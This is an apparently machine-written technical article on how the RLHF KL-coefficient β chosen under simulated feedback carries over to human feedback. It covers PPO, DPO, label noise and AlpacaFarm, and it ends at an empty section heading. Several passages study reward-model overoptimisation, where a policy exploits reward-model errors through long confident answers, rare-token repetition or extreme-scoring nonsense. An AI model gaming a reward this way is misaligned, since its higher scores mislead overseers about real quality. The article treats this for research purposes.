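# Transferring KL-penalty settings from simulated preference feedback to training on human feedback

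## The KL penalty, simulated feedback and what transfer means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training then pushes the language model towards responses that the second model scores highly. Most versions also penalize the language model for drifting away from the model it started as. This is the KL penalty, and the KL coefficient (written β) sets its strength.

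Developers usually find a good β by training several models with different values and checking which model's outputs judges prefer. Human judging is slow and expensive, so researchers often use another language model as the judge while they tune, and bring in people only for the final run. This works only if the value that wins in simulation is also a good value for human labels, which is doubtful. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a Stanford simulator of human feedback, tuned β for both kinds of labels and settled on 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for simulated ones, even though the simulator ranked whole training methods much as human data did.

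### From supervised model to PPO

The standard recipe has three stages, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, traces to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022. First, engineers fine-tune a pretrained model on about 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of merely continuing the text. The result is the supervised fine-tuned model. In the later stages it usually serves as the reference policy, the fixed point from which training measures drift. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. For a language model the actions are responses to a prompt.)

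Next come the preference labels. The supervised model writes two or more responses to each of many prompts (33,000 prompts for InstructGPT), and an annotator marks which of a pair is better. A label of this kind records who won and leaves out by how much. From the labels developers train a reward model, typically a copy of the supervised model with an extra output that produces one number per response. The link between those numbers and the labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring response A to response B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

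$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score changes none of the probabilities. The reward scale is the typical gap between the scores of good and bad responses.

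The last stage needs prompts but no new labels. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The cycle then repeats with new responses. InstructGPT and much of the research since use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which works in small steps and clips updates that would move the language model too far from its own recent version. Clipping sets no fixed limit on the total change over hundreds of steps, which the KL penalty is meant to control.

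### The penalised objective

With the penalty included, PPO tries to maximise expected reward minus β times the KL divergence between the model in training, π, and the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

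Here x is the prompt and y is a response. Training averages the whole expression over many prompts. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when the two are identical.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each of them half the time. After some training the model gives A 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which comes to 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Now let the reward model score A at 1 and B at 0, and compare three policies under three values of β:

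| Share of A : B | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective, β = 0.1 | Objective, β = 1 | Objective, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 (reference) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90 : 10 | 0.90 | 0.368 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| 100 : 0 | 1.00 | 0.693 | 0.93 | 0.31 | −0.39 |

Of these three policies, the one that always answers A is best at β = 0.1, the 90 : 10 policy is best at β = 1, and the unchanged policy is best at β = 2. The scores are the same at all three values of β.

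A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so training code samples responses from the model and averages the log of the ratio between the model's probability and the reference policy's for each one. KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two distributions matters (swapping them in the toy case gives 0.511). Lambert explains that in the order PPO uses, the penalty is large when the model puts a lot of probability on text that the reference policy would almost never produce.

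Developers choose the coefficient β in advance, but the KL distance, meaning the divergence a run actually reaches, depends on both β and other factors, such as the length of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that without a penalty the distance grew roughly with the square of the number of PPO steps. Two runs with the same β can therefore finish at quite different distances if one stops early.

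### Too little penalty and too much

A reward model is an approximation trained on a limited number of labels, mostly for text that the supervised model wrote, and PPO is good at finding responses that it scores too highly. When β is too low, the model's reward keeps climbing while its quality by the true judge first rises, then levels off, then falls. This fall is called overoptimisation. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and the repetition of rare tokens that raise the score through some quirk of the reward model. He distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised model earns more reward even on new prompts,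 but the higher reward no longer reflects higher quality.

If β is too high, the objective is highest when the model stays close to where it began, as in the last column of the table, so the labels and computing time improve the model very little. This failure is easy to miss because the text stays fluent and the training curves stay steady. But the win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the model's response to a fixed baseline model's, hardly moves from that of the supervised model. The size of the missed improvement varies. In AlpacaFarm, PPO raised the human-judged win rate from 44% to 55%, according to Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind it, so too strong a penalty there could have forfeited up to eleven percentage points.

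The best value of β lies somewhere between the two, but it is less clear whether adjusting β is the only way to get the best result. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, all the runs followed the same curve of true quality against KL distance. A stronger penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on the curve, like stopping training sooner. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their other settings. If it holds more widely, the best β always depends on the stopping rule.

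### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with the separate reward model and with sampling during training. It relies on a piece of algebra. For any reward function, the policy that maximises the penalised objective has a known formula, and one can turn the formula round to express the reward in terms of the policy. A response's reward is then β times the log of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference policy's, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt and so drops out of any score gap. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry model gives

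$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\right)$$

and DPO changes the language model directly until the recorded labels are probable under this expression.

The β here has a similar effect through a different mechanism. If annotators prefer A to B four times in five, the expression in the brackets must equal ln 4 to match them, so the model's odds of giving A over B must be 4^(1/β) times the reference policy's. That factor is 16 when β = 0.5 and about a million when β = 0.1. So a small β again means a large move away from the reference policy, though a real run, often a single pass over the data, may stop well short of it.

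Values of the KL coefficient β do not carry over between DPO and PPO. With simulated labels, Dubois and colleagues used 0.1 for DPO and 0.002 for PPO. Lambert thinks β is in many ways easier to tune in DPO than in online reinforcement learning, but says the best value still depends on the model and data.

### Two kinds of simulator

A simulated annotator is a language model prompted to do the labeller's job. It receives an instruction, two responses and some guidance on what makes an answer good, and it chooses one of the responses. The rest of the pipeline runs exactly as it would with human labels. AlpacaFarm uses a pool of 13 such annotators, built from three OpenAI models and a variety of prompts, and flips a quarter of the training labels at random. The pool and the flips are meant to imitate labels from actual crowdworkers, who disagree with one another and with themselves. Researchers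 can check the imitation by paying people to label the same pairs, training on each set of labels and comparing the results.

Gao and colleagues instead used no human judge. In their experiments, the scores of a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT work, define true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as the winner. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these labels and served as the target for training. The gold model then scored the resulting responses. Because it is a program, it can score any number of responses at every stage of a run, so the team could trace in detail how true quality rose and fell. However, its labels are perfectly consistent, and the team did no runs on fresh human labels for comparison. The setup can therefore show what changes the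 best β, but not which β works best with human feedback.

Cost is the main reason for using simulated feedback of either kind. In 2023 Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers about \$300 per thousand comparisons, compared with \$6 for their simulated training labels and \$12 for the noise-free version used for evaluation. Stanford CRFM said the whole simulated process took about a day and \$200, while collecting human feedback could take weeks and thousands of dollars. According to Lambert's figures for 2026, one human preference still costs a dollar or more, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent.

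For tuning β, the cost of evaluation is a bigger problem than the cost of training labels, because a developer can buy the labels once and reuse them for every value, but each β yields a new model to evaluate. In AlpacaFarm, human judgement of one model on the 805 test instructions cost \$242. Evaluating five values would therefore cost about \$1,200, against roughly \$50 with simulated judges, and repeating runs to check whether small differences are real would add to that. Gao and colleagues use a gold model for much the same reason, since the effects are small, the measurements are many, and accurate estimates of preference take a lot of labels.

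### What "it transfers" can mean

Dubois and colleagues say they want to study "algorithms and hyperparameters" in simulation and carry the findings over to the real world. β is a hyperparameter, meaning a setting that a developer fixes before training. The claim that findings about β carry over could mean at least three things, each of which needs different evidence.

Transfer could mean that the β with the highest win rate under simulated labels also has the highest win rate under human labels, with the model, the prompts and the stopping rule unchanged. This would be the most convenient result for a developer, because it would remove the need to tune on human data. Testing it takes a sweep of β under each kind of label, with people judging the models that learned from human labels. An exact match matters less than how much human win rate is lost by using the simulated value. If the win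 rate is nearly flat around its peak, a β that is off by a factor of two lowers it very little, but if the peak is sharp, the same error could lose most of the gain.

A weaker claim is that the same range of coefficients, or the same KL distance, is best for both kinds of feedback. If the range transfers, simulation narrows the search to a few values, and a short sweep on human data can choose among them. If the distance transfers, the best models under both kinds of label are about equally far from the reference policy, even if they need different coefficients. Different coefficients could easily produce the same distance, since doubling both β and every score of a reward model leaves the best policy unchanged. A developer who trusted the distance would ignore the coefficient from simulation and adjust β on the human-label run until its KL distance matched that of the best simulated run.

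The last possibility is that the ranking of methods transfers, so that if PPO beats DPO in simulation, it also beats DPO when both train on human labels. This wouldn't directly show that β transfers, because each method can be tuned separately for simulated and human labels, and the ranking may hold even if every setting has to change. Dubois and colleagues judged their simulator by how well its ranking of methods correlated with the human one. A simulator can pass that test even if the β that works best in simulation is ten times too large or too small for human labels.

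## Theory: what determines the best coefficient

The penalised objective has an exact solution for any reward function, so we can work out on paper much of how β should change when human labels replace simulated ones. If the two kinds of labels differ only in reward scale, the answer is simple. The problem is harder when the reward model makes mistakes, because scale and mistakes can change the best β in opposite directions.

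### The optimal policy

For a given prompt x, the policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. It then divides by the total, Z(x), so that the probabilities add up to 1.

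*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a short proof. Writing the reward as β times the log of exp(r/β), and merging it with the log-ratio inside the KL term, turns the objective into

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and lowers the objective otherwise, so only π* maximizes the objective.

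In the earlier toy case, where two equally likely responses, A and B, score 1 and 0, the best odds of A over B are e^(1/β) to 1. That is 62 to 38 at β = 2, 73 to 27 at β = 1, and about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1. Training would reach these odds if it ran to convergence with a perfect optimiser.

The same equation gives the loss from using a faulty reward model. According to *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), optimising the wrong reward loses β times the KL divergence between the policy that is best for that reward and the policy that is best for the true one. The possible size of this divergence depends heavily on β. *PoEM* (2026), a paper on predicting the results of reinforcement learning, gives a bound: if scores are never off by more than ε, the optimum moves by at most ε²/(2β²) nats. With errors of up to 0.1, it can move by 0.5 nats at β = 0.1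 but by 12.5 nats at β = 0.02. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses this dependence to derive a privacy guarantee, in which a stronger penalty limits how much a sampled response can reveal about any one person's label.

### Why a coefficient needs a reward scale

The optimal policy depends on the reward r and the KL coefficient β only through their ratio, r/β, so multiplying both by the same number leaves the policy unchanged. For example, a reward model whose scores for good and bad responses differ by 1, with β = 0.02, has the same optimal policy as one whose scores differ by 10, with β = 0.2. Readers can therefore infer very little from a published coefficient about how strongly the penalty constrained the model unless they also know the reward scale.

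A simulator can rank responses perfectly and still give the wrong coefficient. Suppose simulated and human annotators agree on which response is better in every pair, but the reward model trained on simulated labels gives scores half as far apart as the one trained on human labels. If nothing else differs, the best β in simulation is half the best β for human labels.

*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of what happens when the reward scale changes but β does not. Enrichment means training on samples that contain more of the rewarded responses than the model itself would produce. If this multiplies the reward signal by α and leaves the KL term unchanged, the penalty is effectively 1/α as strong. In a run with α above 1, the distorted objective kept rising while the original objective peaked at around step 70 and then fell. With α below 1, the original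 objective did not fall, but training levelled off at a much lower reward.

Multiplying the reward and β by the same factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the equivalence is only approximate in real runs. Multiplying both by ten, for example, also makes the gradients ten times larger, which can change the speed and stability of training. Some training code also normalises rewards before applying the penalty, so the scale of the raw scores no longer matters in the same way.

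### DPO and the odds in the labels

In DPO the scale comes directly from the labels. The earlier example of a four-in-five preference is one case of a general rule: if annotators prefer A to B with probability P, the loss for that pair is lowest when

$$\log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)} - \log \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{P}{1-P}$$

The log on the right is the log-odds of the label. A 90% preference has log-odds of ln 9, or 2.20, so the fitted gap between the two log-ratios is 2.20/β.

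A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits the same labels perfectly gives A a score 2.20 higher than B, and the optimal policy for that reward has the same gap. In theory, then, the same β should be best for DPO and PPO. Dubois and colleagues used values that differed by a factor of fifty, so the best β must depend a good deal on things the formula leaves out, such as how rewards enter the PPO code and how far each run gets before it stops.

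If a gold reward model always marks the higher-scoring response as the winner, every P in the formula is 0 or 1, so the log-odds are infinite and no finite gap is the best fit to any single pair. In practice, the reward model trained on these labels ends up with a finite scale, because it trains on each pair only a few times and has to give similar responses similar scores. But that scale depends on how predictable the labels are and how long the reward model trains, as well as how strong the judge's preferences are.

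### What label noise does to the scale

Suppose a fraction η of labels flip at random. A label then favours A either because the judge preferred A and the label survived, or because the judge preferred B and the label flipped:

$$P' = (1-\eta)P + \eta(1-P) = P + (1-2P)\eta$$

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, prove that DPO trained to its optimum on the flipped labels reproduces P′ and not P. With η at 25%, the rate AlpacaFarm used for its simulated training labels, the effect on the log-odds is as follows:

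| Preference before flips | Log-odds | Preference after flips | Log-odds | Ratio of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 55% | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 62.5% | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 70% | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 74.5% | 1.07 | 0.23 |

Near a tie, the ratio approaches 1 − 2η, or 0.5. A unanimous preference becomes 75%, so the log-odds can't exceed 1.10.

Multiplying β by the ratio would restore the original optimal policy only if the ratio were the same in every row. β would have to fall by half for weak preferences and by more than three-quarters for the strongest, but a run has only one β. Any single correction therefore leaves the model too responsive to weak preferences or not responsive enough to strong ones.

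Random flips also make preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry model stop fitting it. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, each score gap is 2.20, and the model puts A ahead of C by 4.39. Flipping 25% of the labels at random shrinks the two smaller gaps to 0.85 each, which implies a lead of 1.69 for A over C, but the labels for A against C then have log-odds of only 1.07. No set of three scores can match all three comparisons, so a reward model can fit them only approximately, and the scores it learns depend on which pairs the dataset contains.

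Not all noise behaves like this. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, compare random flips with what they call uncertain labels, where the judge prefers A with probability σ(gap/ω) and a larger ω means more guessing. Dividing every reward gap by ω only changes the scale. At ω = 2, all log-odds halve, so a 90% preference becomes 75%, and halving β compensates exactly. Human annotators presumably produce both kinds of noise, since they hesitate over close pairs and also click the wrong button. A disagreement rate alone, such as the 20–40% that Liang and colleagues cite from earlier studies, is therefore a poor guide to how much β should change.

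Neither kind of noise changes which response wins more often, as long as fewer than half the labels flip. Im and Li prove that with well-separated preferences and enough data, a model's error rate in telling preferred from rejected responses stays near zero until the flip rate gets close to 50%. A simulator could therefore score very well on a test of picking the better response while its reward scale is off by a factor of two or more.

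### A toy model of scale and error

Noise lowers the scale, which lowers the best β. But it also makes the reward model less accurate, which should call for a stronger penalty. A toy model with invented numbers can illustrate how the two effects combine.

Suppose the true rewards of the reference policy's responses are Gaussian with variance s². The reward model's score is the true reward multiplied by a, plus independent Gaussian error with variance t². Each nat of KL distance also causes harm c, in the same units as true reward, for example by eroding skills that neither the prompts nor the reward model test. A developer wants to maximise true reward minus this harm but can only choose the KL coefficient β.

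The variance of the reward model's scores is a²s² + t². Multiplying a Gaussian by an exponential shifts its mean and leaves its spread alone, so the optimal policy has an average score that is higher by (a²s² + t²)/β, at a KL distance of (a²s² + t²)/(2β²). Only part of the higher score is real, and true reward rises by as²/β. The developer's net gain is

$$\frac{a s^2}{\beta} - \frac{c\,(a^2 s^2 + t^2)}{2\beta^2}$$

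and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\beta^* = c\left(a + \frac{t^2}{a s^2}\right)$$

With a perfect reward model (a = 1 and t² = 0) the best β is just c. The table shows three imperfect ones, with c = 0.02 and s² = 1:

| Scale a | Error variance t² | Share of score variance due to true reward | Best β | KL distance at best β (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 67% | 0.03 | 1 |
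| 0.5 | 0.125 | 67% | 0.015 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% | 0.03 | 0.5 |

If the signal and the error both halve in size, which cuts the error variance from 0.5 to 0.125, the reward model is as accurate as before and the best β halves from 0.03 to 0.015. If only the signal halves, the smaller scale lowers the best β to 0.015, but the lower accuracy raises it back to 0.03. The best β is then the same with clean and noisy labels, so a developer who compared only β could miss the effect of the noise. The best KL distance is half as large with noisy labels, and a noisy run that matched the clean run's KL distance would overshoot it.

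Random flips can lead to either result, depending on where the reward model's errors come from. For pairs near a tie, flipping 25% of the labels halves the score gap but barely affects the sampling error, because the variance of log-odds estimated from n labels is about 4/n with or without flips. Error from having too few labels therefore stays the same size while the gap shrinks, as in the last row. A bias in the judge's own preferences, such as favoring long answers, shrinks along with the gap, and the best β falls.

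In this model, a β twice as large as the best one keeps 75% of the net gain, and one ten times as large keeps 19%. A β half as large as the best one keeps none of it, because the harm from the extra distance cancels the whole improvement, and anything smaller leaves the trained policy worse than the reference policy. If real training were similar, carrying over a coefficient that is too small would be much riskier than carrying over one that is too large. AlpacaFarm used a smaller coefficient for simulated feedback than for human feedback. Stopping early would limit the damage, though, since the run might never reach the distance that a small β allows.

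Only the comparisons between these cases are useful, because the numbers themselves are unrealistic. In the first case, the best policy would raise average true reward by 33 standard deviations at a KL distance of about 830 nats, which is absurd for a language model. The theoretical model also treats a and t² as constants, whereas a real reward model tends to get worse as the policy moves away from the reward model's training text. Most importantly, only the harm c keeps the best β above zero. Without it, true reward rises without limit as β falls. The theoretical model never produces the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, in which true reward itself starts to fall.

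### Heavy tails and dependent errors

The downturn is also absent for some other distributions. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a reward model that returns true utility plus an error. They prove that if the two are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true utility grows without bound as β approaches zero. A distribution is light-tailed if extreme values become rare at least as fast as some exponential. Under these conditions, a weak enough penalty gives higher true utility than any given stronger one, however large the errors are.

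When rewards have light tails, a large increase in average reward requires a large KL distance from the reference policy. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) gives the standard bound for rewards whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. At KL distance K, the average reward can rise by at most σ√(2K), where σ measures the spread of rewards under the reference policy. The Gaussian toy model reaches this limit exactly.

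Heavy-tailed errors remove the limit. For example, a reward model might mistakenly give a nonsense response a score of 1,000, and the reference policy might produce such a response once in a billion tries. A policy that produces it 1% of the time has an average score about 10 points higher, at a KL distance of only 0.15 nats. If a response scoring a million turns up once in 10¹⁸ tries, producing it once in every 100,000 responses also adds about 10 points, at a distance of 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever the reward has a heavy tail, policies exist with arbitrarily high reward at arbitrarily small KL distance. If true utility is light-tailed, these policies are no better than the reference policy. Raising β doesn't help, because a policy can always gain more reward than the penalty subtracts by producing even rarer responses with more extreme scores.

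Training may not find such policies even though they exist. PPO can only reinforce responses that it samples, and Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the dynamics of training. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for random token sequences. Starling's results on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring token sequences found none that a policy could exploit with a small KL divergence. Using the best one 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the space, so it can't rule out sequences that are easier to exploit.

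If reward models have light tails, the theorem seems to imply that overoptimisation should not happen, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors are not independent of true quality. In their small counterexample, true utility is a standard Gaussian. The reward model is accurate for very good and very bad responses, but makes Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 2 on those within one standard deviation of average. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores still come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors. Selecting ever higher scores therefore brings the average true utility back to zero.

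Two reward models with the same scale and overall accuracy can therefore need different penalties because they overrate different responses. A simulated annotator that overrates confident but wrong answers may agree with expert judges as often as a person who overrates friendly answers, but reward models trained on their feedback will mislead PPO at different points.

### Data coverage and sample size

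Reward models make more mistakes where they have few labels, so more labels should allow a smaller β, as should labels that cover the kind of responses the trained policy will write. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyzes a simple version of this trade-off, in which a method samples N responses and picks one at random with a bias towards high scores. Its bound on true reward has one term for the gain from following the reward model more closely and one for the resulting error. When the reward model is imperfect, a moderate bias works best.

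*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds sample size to the trade-off. It defines a policy's coverage coefficient as the average, over that policy's responses, of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. A policy identical to the reference scores 1, and in the two-response toy case a 90 : 10 policy scores 1.64. The main theorem bounds how far the trained model falls short of any chosen target policy. One term in the bound is β times the target's coverage coefficient, which is the loss from holding the model back. Another is proportional to 1/(βn), where n is the number of labelled pairs, and represents the errors that a weak penalty fails to prevent. Balancing the two gives a best β proportional to 1/√n, so four times as many labels would halve it.

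However, this theorem applies to a penalty that adds a second measure of distance, the χ² divergence, to KL. Huang and colleagues argue that KL alone is too weak. If rewards range from 0 to R, a KL penalty can let the probability of a response grow by a factor of around exp(R/β), compared with about 1 + R/β under the mixed penalty. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are about 22,000 and 11. They construct an example in which DPO either overoptimises or is far too cautious at every β, while the mixed penalty works well with a suitable β. Even for the mixed penalty, they see no clear way to choose the ideal β from data, because it depends on the true reward and on coverage, which are both unknown.

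Several papers from 2025 and 2026 work out how much data KL-regularised learning needs, mostly in settings much simpler than a language model. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) covers one-step decisions, where the data only has to cover the optimal policy rather than every policy that training might consider. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) similarly requires coverage only within a certain KL distance of the reference policy. But the optimal policy depends partly on β, the strength of the KL penalty. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) makes explicit that the coverage coefficient changes with β, so a dataset that is adequate at one β can be inadequate at a lower one.

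A smaller β also needs more data for a given level of coverage. In *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the expected shortfall of a simple estimator falls roughly as 1/(βN) for N samples. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) cites an earlier upper bound in which the data needed to get within ε of the optimum is proportional to coverage/(βε). Halving β would then double the data requirement, even before any change in coverage. These results can't identify the best β, though, because they measure success by the penalised objective. A very large β makes that objective easy to optimise, since the best policy is then almost the reference policy.

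Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move for a given number of labels. They model responses as independent draws from a Gaussian distribution of true rewards with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL distance, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most about

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

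where p is the share of all possible responses that are plausible answers to a given prompt. They also show that a suitable choice of comparisons comes within a constant factor of this. Beyond a distance of about log(pM), the labels contain too little information to support any further gain, so the ideal KL distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels. Label noise affects the constants and leaves the logarithm in place.

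To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model label between 600 and 300,000 pairs, and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels. They then used each reward model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses, and recorded the highest gold reward reached as the number of responses increased. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M and 80.3% for √M. The pattern held when they reweighted responses with the exponential formula for the optimal policy, and also when they drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed a third of them. They did not check whether the peak occurred at the predicted distance, train a policy, or use human labels.

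The two theories agree that more labels justify a weaker penalty but differ widely on how much weaker. Suppose a developer tunes β on 100,000 simulated labels and then trains on 10,000 human ones, with the same reward scale. Under the 1/√n rule from Huang and colleagues, the human run needs a β about 3.2 times as large. In the Gaussian model, KL distance is proportional to 1/β², so under the logarithmic rule from Aouad and colleagues β rises by only about 12% (taking p as 1). The first rule comes from a worst-case guarantee for a different penalty, and the second from an average case with idealised responses, so neither is reliable enough to convert one coefficient into another. A developer can avoid the conversion by tuning on the same number of simulated labels as the human dataset will contain.

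## Paired training runs on simulated and human feedback: AlpacaFarm

Researchers can tune the same algorithm on simulated and human labels, starting from the same model, and compare the KL coefficients that work best, rather than calculating a conversion between them. Dubois and colleagues did this for PPO when they built AlpacaFarm, and attributed the tenfold difference between their two coefficients to reward scale. A rough check against their other measurements suggests that reward scale explains only part of the gap.

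### One starting model, two sets of labels

Both pipelines started from LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in 2023. The team fine-tuned it on 10,000 instructions with example answers from Stanford's Alpaca dataset and used the result as the reference policy. This model wrote pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions. Simulated annotators labelled the pairs for one pipeline and crowdworkers labelled them for the other, so both reward models learned from about the same number of labels on the same instructions. The effects of sample size and coverage should therefore be similar for both. PPO took its prompts from a third set of 20,000 instructions.

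Of the 13 simulated annotators, five were prompts for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts differed in format and in the number of worked examples. One GPT-4 prompt asked the model to prefer long answers, and another asked it to prefer short ones. To flip 25% of the training labels, the team replaced half of all labels with coin tosses, which contradict the annotator half the time. Only the other half needed a paid judgement, so training labels cost half as much as noise-free ones.

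The team recruited human annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Of 34 candidates, they kept the 16 who agreed with them most often on a 25-question test (over 70% of the time), and later dropped one whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. Dropping that person presumably made the human labels slightly more like the simulated ones. Annotators could mark a response as better or only slightly better, and chose "slightly" for about 18% of pairs. Training treated both answers alike, so the reward model got no information about how strong a preference was. The human labels cost \$3,000 in total. Slides for a talk by Dubois and colleagues give a price of \$2,000 per thousand labels, nearly seven times the rate paid here, without explaining the difference.

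The two sets of labels looked alike by the usual measures. Without the coin tosses, simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three humans on 65% of pairs, and a fourth human did so on 66%. Humans chose the longer response 62% of the time and simulated annotators 64%. For responses containing lists, the figures were 69% and 63%. The majority votes of four simulated and four human annotators differed on 35–38% of pairs, though some of that is noise, because four inconsistent people can easily produce a different majority on a second try. Simulated annotators also tended to favour text written by their own underlying model and the response they saw first, which the team countered by randomising the order. A developer could not have told from these figures that the two sets of labels needed very different values of β.

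AlpacaFarm measured win rates by having judges compare each trained model's answers with Davinci003's on 805 test instructions from five public collections. Simulated win rates on these instructions correlated closely with those on 200 real requests to a public demo (r² = 0.97 across models). The judges were the 13 simulated annotators, without the coin tosses, in the simulated pipeline and crowdworkers in the human pipeline. The pipelines therefore differ in both the labels used to train a model and the judges who score it, and a difference in the best β could come from either.

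### A tenfold difference in β

For PPO, Dubois and colleagues chose β = 0.002 with simulated labels and β = 0.02 with human labels. They attribute the difference to "changes in the scale of values of the surrogate reward model", meaning the reward model trained on the labels, and add that a suitable β also depends on when training stops. The simulated labels were noisier, so the direction of the difference fits the theory.

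The team set PPO to run for 390 steps of 512 responses each, about ten passes over the prompts, with a fixed β and a learning rate that fell to zero by the end. With both kinds of labels, performance peaked after only 40 to 80 steps, which took less than two hours on a machine with eight GPUs. Much of the protection against overoptimisation therefore came from stopping early, and each β worked in combination with an early stop. Letting the runs finish might have required a stronger penalty for both kinds of labels, and the two β values might not have risen in the same proportion.

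The precision of both values is hard to judge because the paper doesn't list the coefficients the team tried or give win rates for the ones they rejected. Some methods may have had as few as three tuning runs. If the team tried values a factor of ten apart, they would have picked 0.002 for any true optimum between about 0.0006 and 0.006, and 0.02 for any between 0.006 and 0.06. The real ratio between the two optima could then be almost anything from 1 to 100. The team also say they tuned PPO's settings for stable training and quick convergence, so the chosen β may not give the highest win rate with either simulated or human feedback.

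The search on human data also depended on the simulator. Dubois and colleagues trained only "a few models" on human preferences, using ranges of settings they had identified in simulation. If the range for β ended at 0.02, the best value for human labels could be higher. If the team widened the range after seeing results on human labels, then simulation had failed even to identify the right range.

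The evidence is also limited to a single pair of numbers, for one algorithm and one model that is small and old by 2026 standards. The instructions were simple requests without follow-up questions, and the human preferences came from 13 crowdworkers by the team's final count. The result is good evidence that the best coefficients for simulated and human labels can be far apart, but it is too narrow to establish a general rule such as multiplying the simulated value by ten.

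### How much reward scale can explain

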